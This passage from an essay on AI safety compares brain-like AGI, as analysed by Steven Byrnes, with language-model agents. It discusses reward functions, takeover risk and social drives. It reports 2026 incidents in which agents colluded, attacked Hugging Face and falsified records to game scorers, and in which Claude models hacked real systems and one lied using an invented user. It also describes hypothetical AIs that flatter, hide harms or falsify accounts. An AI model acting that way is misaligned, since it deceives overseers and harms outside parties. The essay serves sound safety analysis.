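Byrnes expects engineers to leave out that mess when they copy the cortex, as in his lobster example. The resulting machine would have learning rules and a reward function that a programmer could read, along with a huge body of learned knowledge that nobody could simply read off. A language model also has readable training code and unreadable learned contents, so messiness alone is no longer much of a reason to rank brain-like AI below it.

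The point about compassion holds up better. Copying how a brain learns doesn't copy what a kind person cares about, whether or not the alternative is tidy. It isn't obvious where language models fall on Eth's curve, though. They are not close copies of a brain, yet they learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of both compassion and cruelty.

### How Byrnes's position developed

Byrnes's view has changed less than his calling himself "undecided" in 2020 might suggest. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that the main threat he works on is the same one he had in mind in 2019, when he blogged about AI safety as a hobby. In 2020 he was undecided about whether brain-like AI would be more dangerous than other kinds, and he could hold that position while regarding brain-like AI as dangerous.

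Byrnes had already made a central part of his later argument in the discussion under the 2020 post. Replying to a reader who had compared human intelligence with that of rats, he said that much of the difference outside the cortex serves human social instincts. He didn't think anyone needed to understand those instincts to build general AI, though he thought it would be "awfully helpful" for building one with good aims. He also expected them to be harder to understand than the cortex. If he is right on all three points, engineers will be able to build general AI before they know how to make it kind.

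By 2022, in *Response to Blake Richards*, addressed to a neuroscientist, he was asking the narrower question of which loss functions would give a brain-like system that is definitely not trying to exterminate humanity. A loss function scores a system's errors during training, and here it does much the same job as a reward function. He treated even this minimal requirement as an open question. One reader objected that a system's danger depends much more on its architecture than on its loss function. If so, the right reward function would not be enough to make the system safe.

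In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes "controlled AGI" from "social-instinct AGI". The second is close to what Jilk and his co-authors hoped for, but Byrnes thinks its builders would have to understand good social drives and build them in.

Steven Byrnes puts his probability of doom at 90 per cent and expects language models to plateau, according to the introduction to Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025). The 90 per cent figure is a personal judgement. His forecast about language models matters more to the argument because it explains why he concentrates on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

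In January 2026, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he warned that the wrong reward function would make a brain-like AI "callously indifferent to human welfare", and said that nobody knows the right one. In the June 2026 revision of the series, he treats brain-like AI as a threat to prepare for, not as a plan. His work on human social drives fits this position, because if other people are going to build brain-like AI whatever he thinks of it, someone should first work out what reward function to give it.

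### Four premises

Byrnes's case for special danger has four main premises:

1. A brain-like AI will have nonhuman motives by default, because nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes it care about people.
2. It will need little computing power, perhaps no more than a single graphics chip.
3. It will arrive with little warning, because only 0 to 30 person-years of research may separate an unimpressive system from superintelligence.
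4. Many groups will be able to build it.

The premises support one another. If the AI needs little computing power, more groups can afford to build it, and the chips they need are already in use for other things. If it arrives with little warning, governments have less time to restrict who may build it. The number of builders matters because it can turn a modest risk into a large one. Suppose that twenty groups each build such an AI and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. (They might not be independent. All the groups could copy the same mistake, or the first superintelligence could stop the others.)

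Brain-like AI would still be dangerous if any one of the last three premises were false. If it needed vast computing power, only a few rich companies could build it, but they wouldn't know how to write the reward function either. If there were years of warning, researchers might use the time to solve the problem, but companies might use it to race. A single builder would be enough to cause a catastrophe if its AI were superintelligent and indifferent to human life.

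Showing that brain-like AI would be the *most* dangerous kind takes more. If the last three premises were all false, brain-like AI would be expensive, improve gradually and be confined to a few companies, as is largely true of frontier language models. The comparison would then depend mostly on which kind of AI had the better motives. Which kind came first would also matter. If language models became superintelligent before anyone built a brain-like AI, people might already have lost control, or they might have powerful help in dealing with brain-like AI. Byrnes thinks both cases are unlikely because he expects language models to plateau, but that forecast could be wrong even if all four premises are right.

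The argument depends most on the first premise. If brain-like AI turned out to be kind without anyone having to work out why, low costs and many builders would spread kind machines, and there would be much less reason to fear a sudden arrival. Some danger would remain. Byrnes notes that programmers can put "whatever they want" where the reward function goes, so with many builders, some might deliberately leave the kindness out.

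## The case for staying with language models, and the case against

Anyone who accepts Byrnes's warnings has a reason to prefer language models, because they are the main alternative to brain-like AI. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, argued that such models also had merits. Two philosophers made a similar argument that year. All three were discussing language models built into agents, which programmers had only recently begun to make.

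### Goals in a file

A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly. Suppose someone asks one to organise a conference. The program saves the request as a sentence, prompts the model for a plan, carries out the next step, such as emailing a hotel, and saves the result as a note. Then it prompts the model to check whether the plan needs to change. The goal, the notes and the plan are all in ordinary English, so a person can read them.

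*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that this design makes people much less likely to lose control of a general AI. They think it eases three familiar problems. The first is reward misspecification, where the score used in training doesn't quite measure what the builders want. A robot rewarded whenever its camera sees a clean floor might learn to cover the camera. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where the score is right but the AI learns the wrong goal from it. If every maze in a robot's training had a green exit, the robot might learn to look for green paint rather than the exit. The third is uninterpretability, which means that nobody can look inside a trained network and see what it is trying to do.

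The user of a language agent doesn't have to turn a goal into a score, and the agent doesn't have to infer the goal from a history of scores. People should also be able to predict its behaviour using everyday psychology. If it has noted that it needs a hall and that the booking office opens at nine, it will probably call at nine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their argument holds even if the agent has no real beliefs or desires, as long as it behaves as though it does. They thought the rise of language agents should cut a reasonable person's estimate of the risk from misaligned general AI about tenfold.

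A brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes describes would have all three problems in full, since its motives would come from a reward function.

Christiano gave similar reasons. He thought fears of an AI takeover came mainly from black-box optimisation, in which engineers adjust a large network until its results score well, regardless of how it produces them. An agent that works in small, readable steps depends less on this kind of optimisation. At each step the model predicts what a person would do or approve of, so he expected even the models of 2023 to avoid any part of a plan that people would find unacceptable. He also thought language agents might become as useful as a human before they showed serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

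The weak point is that people can read the file but not the network that acts on it. "Organise a conference" doesn't specify how far the agent may go to get a hall, and the network's training largely determines that. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument online, a reader asked whether such agents would be too slow to compete, whether the underlying model was secure against attack, and what was supposed to happen next. Another critic, Yum, argues that aligning AI probably makes the world less safe because malicious people can use aligned AI. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original claim was about humans losing control of AI, which is a separate danger.

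### Early, expensive and familiar

Christiano also argued that working on language-model agents early would use up the easy improvements before the stakes were high. Companies were spending billions on training language models but, he supposed, perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. If agents mattered, a small later investment in this neglected work, which he called "dry tinder", could produce a sudden jump in ability.

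He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would add back half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those figures, the day lost now and the half day gained later are worth the same to safety research. He thought the later days were worth still more to policymakers, who respond mainly to what AI can already do.

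These are guesses, and the same argument could favour brain-like AI. It gets far less money, so someone could argue that it has the most room for sudden progress later and should be developed early. Christiano's case for agents therefore depends on his other claim, that they are an unusually safe kind of AI to improve.

Christiano saw an advantage in high costs. He thought the world would have been safer if humanity had spent $250 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, back in 2012, with more people and worse computers. In his view, further progress would then have been harder to pay for and easier for governments to regulate. Frontier language models still need large data centres, which limits who can build them.

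Researchers have also had years to study this kind of system. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) looks back at a 2016 essay in which Christiano argued that general AI might come from existing methods without any fundamentally new idea, and that safety researchers should therefore start with those methods. The essay helped set the field's direction. By comparison, few researchers have joined Byrnes in studying the motives of brain-like AI. However, Christiano also warned in 2016 that building general AI with familiar methods wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how to align it.

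By late 2025 some people close to the work thought language models had turned out well so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he thought it would be close but that he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models.

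### A disagreement about training

One reader of Christiano's 2023 argument predicted that companies would not keep to the readable design. The reader thought the fastest way to get better agents was to reward a whole model for succeeding at complicated tasks, and that this seemed "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone hoping to align it. Christiano offered to bet on how agents would develop, guessing that training on end results would make at most a marginal difference to how well they worked.

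The reader was closer to right about training, because companies now rely heavily on rewards for completing long tasks. Christiano was right that agents trained this way would still reason in steps that at least look comprehensible, though how far anyone can trust those steps is a separate question. But current systems no longer quite match the design that he and the two philosophers defended. Training with rewards can give the network other aims, such as passing the test by any means, and these don't appear in the file where the user wrote the goal.

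### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by accident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the exercises were scored so they could trick the scorer into passing them. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

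METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 long transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, writes in a summary that the agents in the transcripts put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their own actions but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They apparently falsified the records with the automatic scorer in mind.

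This is strong evidence against Christiano's expectation that a language agent would reject steps that people find unacceptable. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. His forecast about reward hacking is harder to judge, because by July such agents already matched skilled people at a good deal of software work. But he had offered the forecast as a reason to think the design was safe, and it no longer supports that conclusion for agents this skilled.

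In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems, also during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave it to them. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After further review, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

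The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the target was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped on its own when it realised it was in a real system, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise in the four incidents. That finding doesn't cover a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of that test, in which a Claude agent lied to a software maintainer and invented a second user to support its story.

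In all these cases, the agents understood the tasks they were given in plain English and worked hard at them, but they gave too little weight to the damage they did along the way. Years of safety research had not prevented this, and Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not detect misalignment this severe.

### Christiano's warning

By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast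 as possible, and he hopes governments will slow it down.

In an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. According to Patel's summary, he gives no single current approach to alignment better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

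These are one person's judgements, but Christiano had made the case for language agents, and they weaken two parts of it. He once hoped that early work on agents would make progress smoother. He now sees "very little chance" that the transition to superintelligence will look smooth, in a remark quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The high cost of training also protects less than it seemed to, because a thief doesn't have to pay it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that unsophisticated intruders recently got far enough into both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms.

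### Comparing a tested route with an untested one

No brain-like general AI exists yet, so the absence of incidents shouldn't change anyone's opinion of its safety. The chance of seeing no incidents so far is 1 whether such AI would be safe or extremely dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Even for systems that exist, counting incidents can mislead. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents at that level of severity, but hardly any of those transcripts involved a comparable situation. When researchers built an exercise that could be solved only by attacking something out of bounds, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Nobody can run such an exercise on a brain-like AI that could manage a company, because none exists yet. A small system that stacks blocks would pass, but only because it is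 incapable of hacking.

It would be fairer to compare proposals for brain-like AI with the 2023 plans for language agents than with the behaviour of real Claude models. Those plans looked very good, with readable goals and human-like caution at every step, but companies then trained the agents in whatever way made them most capable. Proposals to give brain-like AI social drives or a careful upbringing are now at the same stage, and a company in a hurry might treat them the same way.

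The comparison also depends on what caused these failures. Reward training is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI's agents were so focused on their scores. If it is the cause, switching to brain-like AI would not avoid the problem, because brain-like AI would learn from reward too. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for its models' biased reasoning, which did not increase during reward training. If the cause is instead something specific to language models, a brain-like AI might not have these failures, though it could have others.

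The best argument for trying something else starts from Christiano's estimate that the present route has about a 50 per cent chance of ending in takeover. If that estimate is right, an alternative could be very dangerous and still be an improvement. But his figure is for development at full speed, so we should compare it with the risk from brain-like AI that the same companies build at the same speed and with the same weak security. Nobody has a good estimate of that risk, and Byrnes, who has studied brain-like AI more closely than most, offers little reassurance about it.

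One advantage of language models is that their failures can be studied. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, and its newer models took the harmful action in its test about 30 per cent of the time, down from 80. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because, in a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after writing that the setting was simulated. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the July attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. If Byrnes is right about how suddenly brain-like AI would arrive, there might be no warning shot before it.

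### Hurrying neither

Rather than replace language models, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks securing them would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. Without that protection, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. According to Constantin, Christiano admits that few people share this view but believes a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

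He was talking about language models, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a new brain-like algorithm. A thief could steal a short piece of code more easily than a data centre, and could soon run it if Byrnes is right about how little computing power it needs. Byrnes himself wishes people would leave the brain's learning algorithms alone, which fits well with Christiano's pause.

Anthropic also says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", so that safety and security research can keep up. That is a weaker commitment than stopping, and the company continues to train frontier models. Christiano was reluctant to hurry even before he became alarmed. In 2023, he thought language agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, but he still strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up their development as a way to make AI safer.

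## Would a brain-like system have human motives?

The language models that broke into outside systems in 2026 gave too little weight to the damage they did. Whether a brain-like AI would give such damage more weight depends on where its motives came from. Byrnes thinks they would come from its reward function, which a programmer has to write.

### The part a programmer fills in

In Byrnes's account, people acquire desires much as the two-year-old learned to avoid the stove. If they have something in mind just before a reward, they start to see it as good in itself, which is how they come to want naps and world peace. A desire fades if it stops predicting reward.

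A programmer who worked out how the cortex learns and copied it in code would still need to write a reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes shows how much depends on that function. A game-playing program like AlphaZero that gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss becomes superb at winning with enough training. Swapping the two numbers would make the same program superb at losing, which takes quite different skills in a game such as Othello.

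Knowing a lot about people would not give a brain-like system human motives. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream and that people who wait there get some. The observer has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Most people would also feel something for Ahmed, such as pity if he looked sad, but Byrnes attributes that to inborn social drives. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking and still kill them.

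He thinks that people imitate one another only when they want to. People are more likely to try skateboarding if they see someone they admire take it up, and less likely if they despise the skateboarder. Training a language model on text involves no such choice. In a human brain, predicting the sound of another person's voice and moving one's own mouth are different operations, and there is no simple way to turn one into the other. A brain-like AI could therefore read everything people have written about kindness and become an expert on it without becoming kind.

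### One learner, three rewards

Imagine a company that delivers hot meals to old people and wants a brain-like AI to run the service. It trains three copies of the same AI, which differ only in their reward functions.

The first copy gets a reward whenever the accounts show a profit. It learns that fresh food and polite drivers keep customers, so for a while it looks like a good manager. But its goal is profit, and it has no reason to give full portions to a customer who is too confused to complain. If it finds a way to alter the accounts without anyone noticing, it will get its reward for that too.

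The second gets a reward whenever people are pleased with it, so it comes to want praise. If it wants immediate praise, it will flatter the owners and hide a case of food poisoning. If it wants praise in the long run, Byrnes expects something worse, because a very powerful AI could get the most admiration by taking control of people and altering their minds.

The third copy has a guessed version of sympathy, which rewards it when it believes a customer feels good and punishes it when it believes a customer feels bad. This copy really wants the customers to be happy, so it might put opiates in the soup. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls the general tendency "ruthless bliss-maxxing". A superintelligence with this motive might keep everyone drugged, or replace humanity with something that could feel more pleasure. Byrnes doesn't consider such a future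 the worst possible, but he thinks hardly anyone would choose it.

All three copies would understand that the company wanted them to feed people and treat them decently, in the same way that the observer knows Ahmed wants ice cream.

### Rewarding good behaviour

The company might try to repair these reward functions by punishing bad behaviour, such as lying. But a penalty for lying applies only when something detects the lie, so in practice it punishes getting caught. An AI can avoid the penalty by being honest or by lying more carefully, and Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn the latter.

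Developers of language models train a separate network to imitate people's ratings and use its scores as a reward. Byrnes doesn't think this would work for a brain-like AI. Language models need only gentle training of this kind, because they already have many human habits and the scores merely favour some over others. Developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. If they push too hard, the model produces harmless nonsense that the network scores highly, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. A brain-like AI would have to build all its behaviour from reward, so gentle training would leave it incompetent. Strong training would make it competent, but it could then exploit the same flaws in the scores through long, effective plans.

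No one can test this argument yet, because the learning algorithm doesn't exist. But it is still a good reason not to assume that a method that has worked for language models will also work for brain-like AI.

Byrnes is more hopeful than some other pessimists, partly because programmers would have more direct control than evolution did. Evolution could influence what people want only by selecting genes for inborn drives, which then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime, whereas programmers would write the drives directly. A brain-like AI would also keep learning from its reward while it worked, so if it misjudged an ordinary action, the result would soon correct it. The correction would come too late if the AI had already rewritten its own reward function or sent a copy of itself to an outside computer. The AI might also avoid experiences that would correct it, as people refuse an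 addictive drug because they don't want to start wanting it.

### Would empathy come by itself?

Some researchers think a learner might pick up kindness without anyone designing it. Beren Millidge argued in a 2023 essay that empathy didn't have to evolve for its social benefits, because it arises naturally when a brain learns to predict reward. For example, an animal that has learned that a wounded paw is bad might apply the lesson to another animal's wounded paw, simply because the two situations are alike. Byrnes quotes Millidge's essay and argues against this idea in *Against empathy-by-default*.

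*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* similarly suggests that people get along because they constantly simulate what others want, and that the simulation may itself produce a weak drive to satisfy those wants, even a stranger's. If this is right, an AI that got better at understanding people would also tend to become better disposed towards them.

Byrnes replies that brains can easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when people like feta but dislike tofu. An animal might flinch the first time it saw another's wound, but the reaction would fade as the animal learned that nothing bad happened to it. For the reaction to last, the animal has to keep receiving real punishment when others suffer, and he thinks evolution built circuits that supply it.

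Psychologists at the University of Southern California linked another person's joy to a reward for the participant. According to USC Dornsife, the university's arts and sciences college, participants came to care more about that person, and the effect continued after the rewards stopped. This gives Millidge some support, because a learned association outlasted the rewards that created it. But the participants already had human social drives, which may have sustained their concern. Researchers could test this by training an artificial learner with no social drives in the same way and checking whether its concern lasted after the rewards stopped.

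### How far the recipe has come

If Byrnes is right, someone has to discover how the brain rewards kindness before anyone can copy it. He complains that few people are trying to find out. A 300-page textbook on reward learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest will cover how to maximize it. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists who work with AI, since nearly all of them study how rewards change the brain rather than what the brain rewards.

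The main obstacle is that the cortex makes up its own concepts. To an inborn circuit, the thought that a friend is in pain is one unlabelled pattern among a vast number of others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a way round this:

1. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Together they switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person".
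2. Other circuits learn which thoughts usually go with this signal, so a person can trigger it by thinking about an absent friend.
3. The signal briefly turns attention away from the person's own body. For a fraction of a second, any feeling that the cortex represents is likely to be the one it attributes to the friend.
4. The steering subsystem reads that feeling and sends a reward if it is pleasant or a punishment if it is unpleasant. For an enemy it does the opposite.

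Byrnes calls the mechanism behind the last step the "compassion / spite circuit" and derives two useful rewards from it. Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy. Approval Reward arises when a friend is thinking about them, and it makes them want to be liked.

*Social drives 2* (2025) traces much of everyday life to Approval Reward. Someone wearing baggy jeans, for example, gets a little reward from imagining the reaction of friends who like that style. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this sort of thing 10,000 times a day. He thinks the habit turns into pride and gives people some inclination to follow norms when nobody is watching. It also leads them to flatter, dodge blame and compete for status.

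This is still a hypothesis. Byrnes is sure about the detectors and fairly confident that the brain reads other people's feelings in this way, but he calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He says the work needs experimental data to support its armchair reasoning.

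In his 2026 notes he asks what would happen if someone put these rewards into an AI. He would use both, so that pride in respecting people's wishes would stop the sympathetic AI from drugging the soup. He doesn't know how strong to make the sympathy, which would overwhelm everything else if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak. He would also like to leave out spite by making the circuit treat everyone as a friend. But he worries that removing spite could interfere with the AI's ability to read people's emotions, since it might have to simulate those emotions to read them.

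To build such an AI, programmers would first need to give the reward function access to the AI's idea of human emotion. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch many videos of people, then looking inside it and labelling the concepts it has formed. Ordinary face and speech detectors could make it pay attention to people. It could then learn sympathy from the videos, but it would need conversations with real humans to learn to value approval. Its builders could choose whose approval it cared about.

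If programmers keep updating the labels as the AI learns, the AI will eventually meet situations in which the labels reward the wrong thing. If they stop updating, its ideas will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did. Byrnes dislikes both options but tentatively prefers to keep updating.

He also worries that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. His remedy is to start with an AI that hates confusion and delights in understanding. He thinks it would come to admire people who feel the same way and then take pride in being honest and clear itself, which is how he explains his own commitment to honesty. He wants this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" to work out what humanity should do about dangerous AI and tell people the answer even if they don't like it. This is currently his favourite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

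### How much is there to copy?

Byrnes guesses that the genome produces compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. A program that short may still be hard to find. The steering regions have an unusual variety of cell types, which Chen and Macosko (2026) describe with a power law in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The number of cell types in a region with N neurons is proportional to N^a, where a is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. A steering region with twice as many neurons therefore tends to have more than twice as many cell types.

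They explain this by the number of separate jobs the steering regions do. To swallow safely, an animal has to move dozens of muscles in the right order while its brainstem keeps track of its breathing and the contents of its mouth and stomach. Swallowing is one of hundreds of inborn behaviours. Chen and Macosko conclude that researchers will have to study thousands of cell types in detail, since they can't count on finding a common design like the one that makes different parts of the cortex so similar.

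Byrnes's guess could still be right, because an AI doesn't need the circuits for functions such as swallowing, and compassion may occupy a tiny part of this machinery. Researchers also have some idea of where to look. They have produced thirst, itching, nausea and what seems to be a feeling of social isolation in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the steering regions has caused shame, despair and extreme generosity. These results show that a small intervention can trigger a social feeling, but an engineer would also need to know what triggers it in ordinary life.

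Chen and Macosko describe the brain's drives as a system of checks and balances. If human decency depends on many drives that restrain one another, an AI with only sympathy and approval drives might behave quite unlike a person.

Their article isn't independent support for Byrnes. They thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping them as they wrote. The cell types come from large atlases of the mouse brain and don't depend on his theory, but he greatly influenced the interpretation.

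### What people show

Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions don't produce a ruthless mind. This assumes that people really care about one another. La Rochefoucauld, the French moralist, thought that even the most disinterested love was a kind of bargain. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Dan Batson argues instead that compassion for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. If he is right, a brain-like AI with suitable drives could want people to do well for their own sake.

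Psychopathy suggests that a capable mind can lack this kind of care. Byrnes suspects that a common form of it comes from low physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that most people feel when they look someone in the eye. In his model, arousal multiplies the strength of the compassion circuit but doesn't affect hunger or most other drives. Someone with very low arousal would plan, talk and want things much as others do, but hurting people wouldn't trouble them much. The explanation is speculative, but the existence of such people counts against the hope of Jilk and his co-authors that intelligence and social drives come together. Byrnes adds that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care end up teaching them to fake caring better. If that is true, a loving upbringing won't make an AI care about people if its reward function leaves out the drive to do so.

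Most of the ordinary people who took part in slavery and genocide presumably had working social drives. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes lists ways sympathy can fail. People may not think about the victims, or may look at them without seeing them as people. They may regard them as enemies or as unimportant, or convince themselves that the victims are doing fine.

Sympathy even gives people a motive to do these things, because another person's suffering is unpleasant and looking away brings relief. Byrnes compares it to litter in a park. A visitor might pick up a single piece but would walk away from a huge, smelly heap. So making an AI more sympathetic might also give it a stronger motive to look away.

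Designers could prevent some of these failures of sympathy. An AI that can't classify anyone as an enemy won't enjoy an enemy's pain. It would be harder to stop the AI from looking away from suffering, since sympathy itself creates the motive to look away. Designers would also have to decide which beings the AI should care about. Human sympathy extends easily to family and never to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI might leave out humans, or care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them at our expense.

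Human decency may also depend on living among people of roughly equal power. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence that nobody could catch might lack that restraint. But he also dreads being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident he is right. He infers that he cares more about being honest than about being found out. He thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power if the AI is set up correctly. His evidence is thin because it comes mostly from examining his own mind. He offers Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, as an example of a powerful man who stayed fairly humble, but admits that Lee never had absolute power.

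### Safe motives that aren't human

Human motives might be the wrong target. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's concepts and drives need not be especially human, as long as they produce safe behaviour in situations where the AI has a chance to do something dangerous.

A reader commenting on Byrnes's 2026 notes suggests making AIs risk-averse, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world, whatever else it wanted.

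Byrnes answers with an example in which a company asks a risk-averse superintelligence how to stop somebody else's rogue AI. The superintelligence could rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of ruling the universe. It could instead give honest advice, with probability X of saving everyone and earning $500. If either choice fails, the rogue AI destroys it and it gets nothing. Ruling the universe is worth at least as much to it as $500, so it will prefer honest advice only if X is above 50 per cent, however much it dislikes risk. It could also tell the company's staff what they want to hear, collect the $500 at once and face the rogue AI later. This option becomes more attractive the more it values a guaranteed payment.

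The reader replies that developers could train all AIs to avoid risk, so that no rogue AI would appear, but this depends on every developer cooperating. The reader also argues that a risk-averse AI would settle for reducing a danger instead of taking over to remove it. Even so, the example still applies where people are unlikely to follow good advice.

### Where a language model's motives come from

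Language models have no inborn drives, but they may have acquired something like human motives from human writing. Byrnes says that when a current model does something skilful, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a human would have done it in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof, which rises to 1 in 1,000 after training on text, 1 in 100 after training on ratings and 30 in 100 after training on problems with checkable answers. Training on text therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten by which the chance increases, or about 95 per cent.

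Byrnes concludes that models pick up human habits along with human abilities. People who write kindly are not usually preparing to betray someone, so a model that has learned to write kindly usually isn't either. He agrees with more optimistic researchers that the models of a few years ago seemed nice and that their niceness wasn't merely a front. He acknowledges that models sometimes depart from human patterns, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

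He expects reward training to change this in two stages. A model trained only on text behaves decently much of the time and incoherently or grumpily some of the time. A small part of its behaviour is kind only until betrayal would benefit the model. Training on ratings removes most of the incoherence, but it can't separate lasting kindness from temporary kindness, because raters can't tell them apart. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which he thinks makes treachery more common. His proportions are guesses, based partly on theory and partly on users' reports that newer models lied and cheated more.

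A model trained only on text would also sometimes produce the proof in his example. Suppose instead that such a model had only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of producing an entirely new proof, and that reward training raised the chance to 30 in 100. Reward training would then contribute 19.5 of the 49.5 powers of ten, about 39 per cent. Language models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so his 99 per cent may now be too high. By his own reasoning, the less a model's ability comes from human text, the less confident people should be that it also has human kindness.

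One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives reward more credit than Byrnes does for the good behaviour of current models. In this reader's view, training on text makes many kinds of behaviour possible, and reward then mostly determines which of them a model adopts. If so, the builders of language models also need to know what to reward, and the two routes differ less than Byrnes suggests.

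The break-ins of 2026 fit his forecast only partly. The OpenAI agents' preoccupation with scores is what one would expect of models rewarded in training for passing tests. But reward training did not increase the biased reasoning of Anthropic's models. People often explain away inconvenient evidence in writing, and the models may have picked up the habit from that writing. If so, the failure came from a human motive.

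Unless developers make a special effort to instill human motives, a language model is more likely than a brain-like AI to have them, because it starts with human habits, even if reward training later weakens them. A brain-like AI would start with none. That could change if someone found a reward function that produced human motives, since it would keep shaping the AI's desires for as long as the AI kept learning. For now, a company building a brain-like AI could easily measure profit and approval but would have no tested way to reward sympathy.

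## Would it be easier to understand and test?

A company that wasn't sure of its reward function would want to examine its AI before trusting it with anything important. Byrnes complains in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that researchers make new kinds of AI sound safe by calling them interpretable. The word can mean at least three things: that people know what each part of the design is for, that they can read what the trained system has learned, or that they can predict what it will do. One doesn't guarantee another. A neurologist knows roughly what a patient's hippocampus is for but can't read the memories in it, and the patient's wife may be able to predict what he will order for dinner without knowing what a hippocampus is.

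### Parts with names

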